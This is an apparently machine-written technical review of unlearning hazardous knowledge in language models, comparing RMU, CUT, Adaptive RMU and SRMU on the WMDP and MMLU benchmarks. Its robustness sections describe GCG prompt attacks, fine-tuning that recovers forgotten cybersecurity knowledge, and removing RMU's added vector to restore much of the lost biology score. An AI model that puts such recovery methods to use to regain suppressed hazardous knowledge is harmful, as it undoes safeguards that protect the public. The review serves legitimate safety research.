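# Unlearning by Editing Activations: Representation Misdirection, Feature-Importance Maps and Weight Edits Compared

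## Unlearning, hidden activations and where an edit is made

Machine unlearning tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest of its abilities. For large language models, that knowledge may be private records or copyrighted books, but in AI safety work it is mostly hazardous science, such as how to make a virus more transmissible or how to exploit a flaw in software. Developers already train models to refuse questions about these topics, but a user who gets around the refusal can still draw on whatever the model learned. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, proposed unlearning as a remedy, since users can't extract knowledge the model no longer has.

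Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified set of training data. On their definition, unlearning updates a model trained on a dataset D to forget a subset F. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if the updated model has the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on D without F, and approximate if some stated distance between the two distributions stays below a tolerance. Much of the work on hazardous knowledge fails this standard, since "hazardous biology" is not a list of documents and researchers rarely have a retrained model to compare against. Yoon and colleagues would call that work suppression or obfuscation. That seems a fair complaint, though "unlearning" is still the usual name for the wider family of methods.

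Retraining without the unwanted data would meet the strict definition, but *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes it as computationally intractable for large language models. *FAME* (2025) cites a result by Yao and colleagues that unlearning can take over 100,000 times less compute than retraining. At modest scale, training from scratch on cleaned data is feasible. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after filtering out text on dual-use biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute. Most of the compute went to training, which a developer would have to repeat for each new thing to be forgotten.

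### The forget loss and the retain loss

Most methods share a recipe. The developer collects a forget set, which is text standing for the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, which is text standing for what the model must keep. A short further round of training then drives down a loss with two parts, which Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write in this general form:

total loss = α_f × (forget loss) + α_r × (retain loss)

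The two positive constants set how much benign ability the developer will trade for forgetting. Methods differ in their choice of forget loss and retain loss. In gradient ascent, the forget loss is the model's usual next-token error with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting forget text. In RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues published with their benchmark, the forget loss falls as the model's internal state on hazardous text approaches a fixed random vector. The retain loss is often the ordinary next-token error on benign text, but in RMU it penalizes any drift of the internal state from that of the original model.

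The retain loss protects only the knowledge represented in the retain set. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tried to make a model forget biology and kept medicine, chemistry and earth science out of the optimization. They describe that neighbouring knowledge as "left undefended".

### What happens inside the model

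A language model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer of a standard transformer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it received. The running sum is the residual stream, and the path that carries the old vector forward is a skip connection.

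*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the MLP block's computation in three steps. The block first multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, which produces a longer vector, and adds a constant vector called the bias. It then applies a nonlinear function to each entry. Finally, it multiplies the result by a second weight matrix, which restores the original length, and adds another bias. In the small models that Wybitul and colleagues trained, which have 254 million parameters and 16 layers, the residual stream holds 1,024 numbers per token and the middle of each MLP block holds 4,096.

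A hidden activation, or representation, is the vector the model computes at a given layer for a given token. A feature dimension is one coordinate of that vector and, despite the name, need not match any single human concept. Activations differ with every text, even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

The point in a layer where a method takes its activations also matters. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the MLP output in a Llama model was only 40–70% of the size of the full vector leaving the layer. The rest comes from attention and the skip connection, so an intervention on the MLP output alone misses a good part of what the layer passes on.

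### What WMDP and MMLU measure

Forgetting is usually measured with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 four-option questions that experts wrote on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues wanted a test they could publish, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge and leave out the most sensitive facts. The evaluator takes whichever of the letters A to D the model rates most probable, and guessing yields 25%. Zephyr-7B, an open model used throughout this literature, starts at 63.7% on the biology questions and 44.0% on the cybersecurity questions. Complete forgetting would therefore lower its score by only 19 points in cybersecurity, compared with 39 in biology. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

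Most papers use MMLU to measure utility, the ability that remains on benign tasks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this set of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Random guessing again scores 25%, and Zephyr-7B scores 58.1% before unlearning.

The MMLU average can hide a large loss in one subject. If its 57 subjects count equally, a 30-point drop in virology lowers the average by about half a point. MMLU also doesn't test whether a model can still hold a conversation. After Li and colleagues applied SCRUB, an older unlearning method, to Zephyr-7B, the model still scored 51.2% on MMLU, but its score on the dialogue test MT-Bench fell from 7.33 to 1.43.

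WMDP has a different weakness, in that a test-taker can score well without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) puts the figure at 42%, and reports that a small Gemma model got 172 questions right under every ordering of the options, 39 of them even without the question. To address this, O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left a subset of 868. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others.

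Someone ignorant of virology but good at exams would score above the 25% expected from chance. A model that falls to chance may therefore have lost its ability to guess along with its knowledge, or may have stopped processing the question properly. Results from O'Brien and colleagues give some support to this reading. Their filtered models, which had seen little or none of the dangerous text, scored at chance when rating answers separately. On multiple choice, though, they did slightly better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text.

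A low score also does not show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Li and colleagues concede that answer accuracy cannot settle this, since a model may contain knowledge that its outputs do not reveal. Yoon and colleagues give a related reason for classifying WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability, which is that it does not compare the model with one that never trained on the data.

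### Goal, storage and selection

Researchers often divide unlearning methods into those that edit activations and those that edit weights. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) contrasts parameter-space with activation-space techniques. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) has a "parameter-centric" group, and *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods by "intervention level". These labels combine three questions that have separate answers.

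One difference between unlearning methods is whether the developer defines the goal in terms of outputs, activations or parameters. For gradient ascent, the goal is an output change, a lower probability for certain tokens. For RMU, the goal is defined in terms of activations. Weight Divergence Regularization, which Wybitul and colleagues included in their tests, uses a goal defined in terms of parameters. It trains on the retain set while rewarding distance between the new weights and the old, and its loss has no term for forget text.

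Unlearning methods also differ in where they store the change. Some edit the weights, so the change is included in every copy of the model and acts on every input. Others alter activations while the model runs, without changing the weights, so anyone who has the model files can run the model without the intervention.

Methods also differ in what they select. Some select feature dimensions, directions in activation space, or individual weights, while others select nothing within the layers they train.

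| Method | Goal stated in | Change stored in | What it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | outputs | weights | nothing |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | parameters | weights | nothing |
| RMU | activations | weights of three layers | nothing |
| SRMU | activations | weights of the target layer | feature dimensions |
| Weight saliency mask | usually outputs | weights | individual weights |
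| Sparse autoencoder intervention | activations | an intervention at run time | learned features |

RMU and its descendant SRMU (Selective RMU) both train a model's weights to change its activations. Li and colleagues compute the RMU loss at one layer and update the weights of that layer and the two before it. Wybitul and colleagues did the same in their replication, with the loss at layer 7 and updates to the MLP weights of layers 5, 6 and 7. Chen and colleagues, who introduced SRMU, call it an "activation-editing framework" and contrast it with "indiscriminate model weights perturbations", but in their method section, training updates the parameters of the target layer. SRMU adds an importance map, which scores each feature dimension and shapes the target that activations should move towards. The map does not directly limit which weights in that layer may change.

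### How a weight change spills over

A single linear layer shows why it matters where an edit is stored. For an input h, the layer computes W·h plus a bias. If training changes the weights by ΔW, the output shifts by ΔW·h, which depends on the input. Xu and colleagues use this identity to put weight training and activation steering into one formula. Steering adds a fixed vector to an activation while the model runs, which is equivalent to changing the bias, so the shift is the same for every input.

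Suppose the layer's input is (1, 0.5) on a piece of forget text and (0.2, 1) on a piece of retain text, and a developer wants to move the forget output by some vector δ. Many choices of ΔW would do this. The smallest, counted by the sum of its squared entries, lies along the forget input:

ΔW = δ · (1, 0.5) / 1.25, where 1.25 = 1² + 0.5²

*Learning without training* (2025) contains a proof of the general result for updates of this simple form (rank one, in the language of linear algebra). Gradient descent also arrives at this ΔW if it starts from the original weights and minimizes the squared error on the forget output alone. Now apply the same ΔW to the retain input:

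ΔW · (0.2, 1) = δ · (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.25 = 0.56 δ

The retain output moves by more than half of the intended shift, even though the retain text was not used to choose the update. The 0.7 in the numerator is the inner product of the two inputs, which measures how far they point the same way. If they were at right angles, the retain output would not move. *AnyEdit++* (2026) uses the same decomposition for knowledge editing, the rewriting of single facts. It splits the effect of an update on any one input into a wanted signal and "crosstalk" from the other edits, which grows with a generalized inner product. A steering vector applied to every text would do worse here than the weight change, because it would move the retain output by all of δ.

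Selecting feature dimensions does not change the ratio. If δ is zero in nine of ten output coordinates, the retain output does not change in those nine but still shifts by 0.56 of δ in the tenth. A sparser target reduces the number of coordinates affected, but the proportion of δ that reaches the retain output depends on the inputs.

A retain loss does discourage changes to retain outputs. In this example, a different update, δ · (1, −0.2) / 0.9, moves the forget output by δ and leaves the retain output unchanged, but it requires a weight change 27% larger. Some methods construct such updates directly by projecting out the overlap with the retain input. The required weight change grows as the two inputs become more alike, and if they are parallel, no such update exists. Real retain text supplies many thousands of inputs, so an update is unlikely to leave every retain output unchanged.

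Real layers are also nonlinear. Adila and colleagues show that small weight changes and small activation changes have closely related effects on an MLP block, but the match holds only to first order and depends on where in the layer the intervention is made. Miksa and colleagues, who work mainly on image models, split ΔW·h in actual layers into a shift common to all inputs, a part along the directions in which forget activations vary, and the rest. They penalize the common shift because it affects forget text and retain text alike.

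Across a whole model, this overlap is called entanglement, the degree to which forget and retain text use the same activations. Wybitul and colleagues define it more broadly, to include shared processing pathways and parameters, but they too measure it on activations. They take 1,024 examples from a pair of domains, average each example's final-layer activations over its tokens, scale the result to unit length, and compare the two sets of points. One of their three metrics, the Variance Entanglement Score, compares the spread within each set to the distance between the sets. That score goes back to *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024).

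Such a score is at best a rough guide to spillover, because it describes averages at the last layer, while RMU in the same experiments changed layers 5 to 7, and the spillover in the worked example happens token by token. Chen and colleagues use a cruder measure, the share of words and word pairs that the forget and retain texts have in common. Two texts can share much of their vocabulary and still produce quite different activations, so overlap in wording is weak evidence of entanglement in this sense.

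## RMU: pushing hazardous activations towards a random vector

RMU grew out of Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT), which Li and colleagues published with the first release of the WMDP benchmark in March 2024. They designed CUT to give a model the internal state of a novice whenever it reads hazardous text. In April they replaced the novice target with a random vector and reported that the result was about as good.

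### CUT, the first version

CUT needs a direction in activation space that stands for not knowing a subject. Li and colleagues took it from two prompts, which they ran through the original model before subtracting one activation from the other:

control vector = activation("You are a novice at X") − activation("You are an expert at X")

For biology, X was each of the categories of the WMDP questions, such as bioterrorism. For cybersecurity, it was each of six phrases, including "penetration testing" and "malware analysis". Each training step used one of the resulting control vectors, chosen at random. The target for a piece of forget text was the original model's activation on that text plus c times that vector, with c set to 50.

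Li and colleagues argued that this kind of control vector is more precise than a generic direction, and the first results looked good. Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. In the release announcement, they wrote that unlearning methods, unlike refusal training, remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

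On 23 April 2024, Li and colleagues wrote in the project's code repository that they had turned CUT into "a simpler method with similar performance", now called RMU. They presented only RMU in the version that appeared at the ICML conference that summer.

If a random vector does as well, the novice-minus-expert direction was probably not what made CUT work. This isn't conclusive, because RMU also dropped the original activation from the target, and a meaningful direction might still matter when the target includes that activation.

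Comparing the headline scores doesn't show how similar the two methods are, because the test changed on the same day. Li and colleagues fixed formatting errors and removed cybersecurity questions that were too long to evaluate conveniently and biology questions with too little potential for misuse, which reduced the set from 4,157 questions to 3,668. The unmodified Zephyr-7B's score fell from 65.5% to 63.7% in biology and rose from 42.9% to 44.0% in cybersecurity. Copies of the paper with the CUT text still circulate under the same title, so a score quoted from "the WMDP paper" may belong to either method and either question set.

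### The RMU loss

Write h(t) for the activation at layer ℓ on token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) for the activation of the original model, of which the developer keeps a frozen copy. The RMU loss is then:

forget loss = average over forget tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over retain tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each term is a squared distance. The developer draws each entry of u at random between 0 and 1, rescales the vector to length 1, and keeps it fixed throughout training. The coefficient c is therefore the length of the target. The weight α sets how heavily the loss penalizes drift on benign text relative to distance from the target on hazardous text.

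The direction of u is only partly random, because all its entries are positive and every possible u therefore lies in the same corner of the space. For long vectors, the cosine of the angle between two independent draws is about 0.75, an angle of roughly 41 degrees. If the entries could take either sign, the two draws would be almost at right angles. Two developers who run RMU with different random seeds therefore push hazardous activations in broadly the same direction.

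Li and colleagues used different settings for each model: c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 for Zephyr-7B, c = 300 and α = 350 for Yi-34B, and c = 300 and α = 1,600 for Mixtral-8x7B. A developer with a new model has to search for c, which varies widely, and for the layer ℓ. With α at 1,200, a retain activation that drifts by a distance of 1 adds as much to the loss as a forget activation about 35 away from its target.

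### One training step

A single step for one subject, say biology, goes as follows.

1. The developer takes a small batch of forget text and a small batch of retain text.
2. The model under training processes the forget text, and the program reads off the activation at layer ℓ for every token. It computes the squared distance of each from c·u and averages them.
3. Both the model under training and the frozen copy process the retain text. The program compares their activations at layer ℓ token by token and averages the squared distances.
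4. The program adds the two averages, with the second multiplied by α, and works out how each trainable weight affects the sum.
5. The optimizer changes the MLP weights in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. All other weights stay as they were.

The next step does the same for cybersecurity, and the steps keep alternating between the two subjects. Li and colleagues updated only three layers, which saved the memory they needed for a model with 34 billion parameters.

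At the first step, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the retain loss and its gradient are both zero and only the forget term changes the weights. From the second step on, the retain term counteracts the first update's effect on the activations for benign text. The size of the correction needed depends on the overlap of inputs described in the previous section.

RMU computes its loss from activations at layer ℓ, without using questions, answers, next-token probabilities or anything from later layers. The model's outputs still change because later layers receive activations they can't use. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, by Dang, Pham and colleagues, attributes this to lower confidence in each token.

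The training is also short. Chen and colleagues reran RMU with the optimizer settings of the earlier work, using 150 steps of four passages each. That makes 600 passages of forget text, cut off at 512 tokens for biology and 768 for cybersecurity.

### A different formula in the SRMU paper

Chen and colleagues describe RMU with a different equation, in which the new activation is h₀(t) + c·u, the original activation plus the random vector. This differs from the loss that Li and colleagues published for RMU and has the same form as CUT's target, with a random vector in place of the control vector. Other papers, including *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), give the target as c·u alone. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) treats the two as separate methods, RMU with the target c·u and a variant called Random Steering Vector that adds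 a random vector to the original activation.

The difference affects what a model can still do with hazardous text. Suppose two forget tokens have the original activations (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the random vector times c is (2, 2). Adding it to the activations gives the targets (5, 3) and (3, 4). These differ by the same vector as the original activations, so a later layer with a suitable bias could undo the shift completely. Under the published loss, both tokens have the target (2, 2). If training reached that target exactly, layer ℓ would output the same vector for every hazardous token, and later layers could not use that vector to distinguish the tokens.

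Chen and colleagues got RMU scores close to the published ones (28.8% in biology, 28.0% in cybersecurity and 56.9% on MMLU), so the slip may be confined to the equation. It still affects how one reads the comparison with their own method, SRMU, whose target also leaves out the original activation. In that respect, SRMU is more like the published RMU than their description suggests.

### Forget text, retain text and the choice of WikiText

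Li and colleagues did not train on WMDP questions because they wanted a method that generalizes from a limited sample to a whole field. For biology, the forget set consists of biomedical papers from PubMed. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for terms such as "firewall bypass", had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive content, and kept those rated 9 or higher.

The question writers worked from these biology papers. The test does require generalizing from papers to questions, but the forget set contained most of the facts behind the questions. A better check of generalization is a set of 122 biology questions that experts had judged too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning with CUT, models scored about the same on these as on the public set. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, although questions written through the same process probably draw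 on many of the same papers.

Li and colleagues settled on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They also collected harmless text on the same subjects as the forget sets, which covers the knowledge most at risk from unlearning. For biology, they sampled general papers from PubMed, leaving out the forget papers and anything that matched the hazardous keywords. For computing, they gathered GitHub passages on topics like databases and operating systems. But unlearning worked better when the retain text was clearly different in content from the forget text. Their explanation is that a model trained to preserve its activations on closely related text relearns what it should forget. They released the biology and computing retain sets for future methods to use.

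Chen and colleagues later measured the effect of this choice by rerunning RMU on Zephyr-7B. With WikiText as the retain text, the biology score fell to 28.8%. With retain text from the same domain as the forget text, the biology score fell only to 48.5%, and the cybersecurity score was 41.1%, only 3.7 points below the original model's.

The weaker forgetting is unsurprising, because general biology and hazardous biology produce similar inputs to the layers under training. A retain loss with a weight of 1,200 therefore penalizes almost any change that would move the hazardous activations. "Relearning" may be a misleading word for this, since the loss could prevent much of the forgetting rather than reverse it. MMLU was also lower with same-domain text, at 51.9% against 56.9%, probably because a narrow retain set leaves most of MMLU's subjects unprotected.

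### Results on three models

Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. Yi-34B is a chat model from the Chinese company 01.AI. Mixtral-8x7B, from the French company Mistral, sends each token through a few of its many expert blocks. All scores are percentages except on MT-Bench, the dialogue test, which is scored out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
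|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU removed between 79% and 89% of each model's margin above chance and lowered MMLU by one or two points. The older methods in the same comparison either removed much less or did far more damage. The larger models started with more hazardous knowledge and ended at about the same level as Zephyr-7B, so RMU does not seem to weaken with model size, at least over this range.

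The biology scores of 31% to 34% are still above chance by more than sampling error would explain. They are also well below the 46% that a model would score by always picking the longest answer, which is consistent with the model no longer processing the questions normally.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Overall MMLU accuracy changes little, but accuracy drops sharply in subjects close to the target. Li and colleagues report that RMU preserves college biology and college computer science fairly well but removes much of the model's introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. CUT had done the same. Under CUT, Zephyr-7B fell from 52.4% to 22.9% in virology, which is no better than guessing, and from 63.0% to 50.0% in computer security, while college biology barely changed (65.3% to 64.6%). Yi-34B fell from 84.0% to 46.0% in computer security and lost 15 points in college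 computer science.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, WikiText, which contains little that would help the model learn to distinguish hazardous virology from textbook virology. Their own experience and the rerun by Chen and colleagues suggest that using same-subject text in the retain set makes the model forget much less of the hazardous material. Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, instead blame the method, because RMU has no guidance on which locations in the representation to unlearn.

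A side experiment shows the same problem with subjects other than weapons. Li and colleagues used textbooks to make Zephyr-7B forget the physics, law or economics questions in MMLU, then tested it on a closely related subject it was supposed to keep. This is the fairest comparison of CUT with RMU because both methods started from identical scores. Each cell gives the score before unlearning, after CUT and after RMU.

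| Subject to forget | Questions to forget | Related subject to keep | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 / 22.2 / 27.0 | mathematics: 34.6 / 33.5 / 29.2 | 58.6 / 56.6 / 57.1 |
| Law | 56.7 / 22.9 / 27.8 | jurisprudence: 71.3 / 32.4 / 37.0 | 58.6 / 50.8 / 54.5 |
| Economics | 60.2 / 29.0 / 27.3 | econometrics: 45.6 / 36.8 / 41.2 | 58.6 / 56.1 / 55.0 |

RMU lowered scores less than the other method did in jurisprudence and econometrics but more in mathematics, which is roughly consistent with "similar performance". When RMU was used to unlearn law, the model lost 34 points in jurisprudence, more than the 29 it lost on the questions it was meant to forget. In econometrics, the neighbouring subject in another pair, it lost only four. The loss in the neighbouring subject clearly varies between pairs, but three pairs are too few to say why.

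### The threat model and the first robustness tests

Li and colleagues designed RMU for models that users reach only through an API, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Attackers with this access can write adversarial prompts and may be able to pay for fine-tuning on harmful data. The provider can apply unlearning after the fine-tuning and before deploying the model. Approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, could still access the original model.

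This threat model excludes attackers who hold the weights. In the CUT version, Li and colleagues unlearned cybersecurity in Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr, then trained it further on cybersecurity text until the loss levelled off, and its WMDP score recovered. They identify this text as the benign retain corpus in the description but as the forget corpus in the figure caption. Recovery using the retain corpus would be more worrying, because an attacker would then need no hazardous material.

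The prompt attack tested was GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of odd-looking tokens that makes the model comply when added to a request. It succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but had produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one A100 processor. The experiment covered one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement of the model's resistance.

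Li and colleagues ran a more systematic test with linear probes, simple classifiers that here predict the correct option, from A to D, from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. They trained probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that the method does more than hide the information superficially.

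The probe results don't fully support that conclusion. RMU leaves every layer below ℓ−2 unchanged, so a probe there reads the same activations as in the original model, and its failure is no evidence of unlearning. From layer ℓ upwards, a linear classifier has little to separate because the loss has trained hazardous activations towards a single vector. The probes confirm that the answer is hard to read from the scrambled activations, but they don't examine the weights above layer ℓ, which RMU never changes and which may hold much of the knowledge.

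## Why a random target suppresses answers, and what it costs

RMU trains activations at one layer and leaves every later layer as it was, so any explanation of the wrong answers has to cover what those later layers do with the vector they now receive. Dang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on steering latent representations, argue that this vector makes the model's scores for the next token noisy, so the model loses confidence and produces wrong or nonsensical text. Part of their argument is a short proof that depends on an assumption about where hazardous activations end up.

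### From a fixed target to noisy scores

A language model ends by multiplying its last activation by a matrix W, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Write g for everything the model computes between layer ℓ and that final multiplication. Dang and colleagues assume that after successful unlearning, every token t of a hazardous text has this activation at layer ℓ:

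h(t) = c·u + ε(t)

Here ε(t) is a small error from a normal distribution with the same variance η in every direction. The logits for the next token are then:

logits = W·g(c·u + ε) ≈ W·g(c·u) + W·J·ε

J is the Jacobian of g at c·u, the matrix of how much each output of g changes per unit change in each input. The approximation keeps only the first-order term, which is reasonable if ε is small. A fixed matrix times a normally distributed vector is normally distributed, so the logits follow a normal distribution with mean W·g(c·u) and covariance η·W·J·Jᵀ·Wᵀ.

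Only that last step is proved. The rest is assumed: that all hazardous tokens land near one point, that what remains of the original activation behaves like pure noise, and that the later layers are close to linear around that point.

The result also doesn't show that the noise is large enough to matter. Suppose the later layers turn c·u into a logit of 4 for one token and 3 for the runner-up, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two noises are independent, the order would flip on about 8% of hazardous inputs, and the model would pick the same token on the other 92%.

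Dang and colleagues argue that a larger c makes the logits more random, because the variance of c·u grows with c². But the developer draws u once and keeps it fixed, so that variance describes differences between models trained with different random seeds, not between one model's answers to different questions. Dang and colleagues also concede that g is too nonlinear for a complete analysis.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation. As training gets closer to its target, ε shrinks and the logits approach the constant W·g(c·u). *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that the model must then answer different questions alike. Attention can't restore the differences between tokens, because a weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. A model can score at chance without answering randomly, because giving the same letter every time on a four-option test scores about 25% if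 the correct letters are evenly spread.

*Forget What Comes Next* proposes PINT, a method with a weaker goal than RMU's: the final-layer activation must be statistically independent of the correct next token, but the model can still give different answers to different questions. The paper proves that RMU's forget loss, if computed at the final layer, is an upper bound on PINT's. By this standard, RMU does more to the activations than forgetting requires.

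### Confidence and alignment in practice

Dang and colleagues tested their prediction on Zephyr-7B. They gave the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP to the original model and to RMU models trained at layer 7 with c set to 1, 2, 5 or 10. Each model generated 30 tokens per question, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and they recorded the largest logit at each step, called MaxLogit. The RMU models' MaxLogit values formed a roughly normal distribution that was narrower and had a lower peak than the original model's.

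The lower peak supports the claim of reduced confidence only indirectly, because probabilities depend on the differences between logits. If all of a model's logits fell by 5, it would be just as confident as before. The narrower spread is at least as consistent with a nearly constant output as with a noisy one.

They also checked part of the assumption by measuring the cosine of the angle between u and the activations on the forget texts. The cosine rose with c, and for c = 5 and c = 10 the values peaked near 1, so these activations pointed almost exactly along u. This is good evidence about direction, at least on the training text, but it reveals little about what remains in ε. If a leftover of length 2 sits at right angles to c·u, the cosine is 0.45 for c = 1, 0.71 for c = 2, 0.93 for c = 5 and 0.98 for c = 10, even though the leftover, and any information in it, is the same each time.

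Dang and colleagues derive the link between c and alignment differently, by solving for the c that minimizes the difference between the later layers' output for c·u and their output for the average forget activation. RMU doesn't minimize this difference. If the average comes from the original model, doing so would disturb the model as little as possible, which is the opposite of unlearning. The measured cosines are therefore better evidence for the link than the derivation.

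The assumption does help explain why GCG, the prompt attack in the previous section, produced only gibberish. GCG uses gradients to decide which tokens to change. If layer ℓ outputs c·u whatever the tokens are, the gradient is close to zero and gives the attacker no guidance. This makes a working prompt harder to find, but it doesn't show that none exists. Dang and colleagues didn't test attacks that work without access to the model's internals, which they leave to future work.

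### A large vector on hazardous prompts

In July 2024, Arditi and Chughtai spent a few days studying the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released. They compared its activations with the original model's on a handful of hazardous prompts. The two sets of activations stayed similar until the output of layer 7, where RMU computes its loss. There, the RMU model's activations abruptly changed direction and grew much larger in magnitude. The text the RMU model generated degenerated into line breaks, repetitions of "The" and unconnected words.

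They concluded that RMU works mostly by adding a large, meaningless vector to the residual stream in hazardous contexts and doing nothing elsewhere. Removing the effect of that vector restored about 71% of the lost biology score and 45% of the lost cybersecurity score.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the assumption. If hazardous activations were c·u plus pure noise, subtracting c·u would leave the later layers with no useful information. Much of the original activation must therefore remain in ε, probably because the skip connections carry it past the edited layers. The resulting activation is closer to the original plus a large vector than to the replacement that RMU's loss is meant to produce.

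The part of the score that did not recover may reflect deeper damage. Arditi and Chughtai note that the RMU code changes only the second weight matrix of each MLP block, which determines what each neuron (one entry in the middle of the block) adds to the residual stream. They suggest that neurons active on hazardous text now add the meaningless vector instead of their previous useful output. Their preliminary checks were inconclusive, and they inspected only one pair of models.

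### Why RMU fails in later layers

Dang and colleagues trained RMU on Zephyr-7B with the loss at each layer from 3 to 31, keeping c at 6.5. Unlearning worked at layers 3 to 10 but was less effective at layers 11 to 31. They attribute this to the length of the activations. In the early layers, forget activations start out shorter than 6.5 and grow towards it during training. In the middle and later layers, they are already longer than 6.5 and their length doesn't change, so the forget loss fails to converge.

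A target that is too short probably stops the training because the original activations are hard to cancel. The loss does penalize activations for being too long, but they differ from token to token, so cancelling them is harder than adding one common vector to every hazardous token.

Suppose the original activation is at right angles to u and has length 3. Its squared distance from the target c·u is 9 + 42.25 = 51.25, and adding c·u removes 42.25 of that, or 82%. If the original has length 20, the squared distance is 442.25, and adding c·u removes less than 10%. It also turns the activation by only 18 degrees, compared with 65 degrees for the shorter one, so later layers can still use most of the original.

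Deeper layers also respond less to noise. When Dang and colleagues added a fixed noise vector to the average forget activation, the relative effect on the output shrank with depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Both findings suggest that RMU needs a larger c in deeper layers.

### Adaptive RMU

Their remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the length of the target in proportion to the original activation:

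forget loss = average over forget text of ‖h − β·‖h₀‖·u‖²

Here ‖h₀‖ is the length of the frozen model's activation on the same text. Dang and colleagues tried β = 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5, which makes the target five times as long as the original activation. The direction u and the retain loss stay the same. The program can compute the lengths once and store them, so training takes no extra time. A developer still has to search for β, but no longer needs a separate c for each layer.

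These are the scores for Zephyr-7B with the loss at layer 7:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

With 1,273 biology questions, an accuracy of 23.7% is within sampling error of guessing. Adaptive RMU causes more forgetting than RMU, but it also lowers the MMLU score more, by 3.1 points compared with 1.3.

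Adaptive RMU's gains over RMU were larger in later layers. It reduced average accuracy by a further 13.1% in biology and 3.6% in cybersecurity over layers 3 to 10, and by 15.6% and 9.6% over layers 11 to 31. But the comparison favours Adaptive RMU, because RMU used c = 6.5 at every layer, whereas Li and colleagues had tuned c for each model and gone as high as 300. The sweep supports the claim that later layers need a longer target, but it doesn't show that the length has to adapt to each text. Adaptive RMU is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

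Dang and colleagues repeated the sweep on three other models. Each cell below gives the biology score followed by the MMLU score.

| Layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 / 60.0 | 71.2 / 62.0 | 67.3 / 58.7 |
| 7 | 26.1 / 56.5 | 29.3 / 60.0 | 26.3 / 55.7 |
| 11 | 27.4 / 48.1 | 64.9 / 61.3 | 27.6 / 35.1 |
| 17 | 30.3 / 45.4 | 35.5 / 61.3 | 27.4 / 56.7 |
| 24 | 53.2 / 59.7 | 56.7 / 61.5 | 61.1 / 58.2 |
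| 31 | 64.8 / 60.1 | 70.4 / 62.1 | 66.0 / 58.2 |

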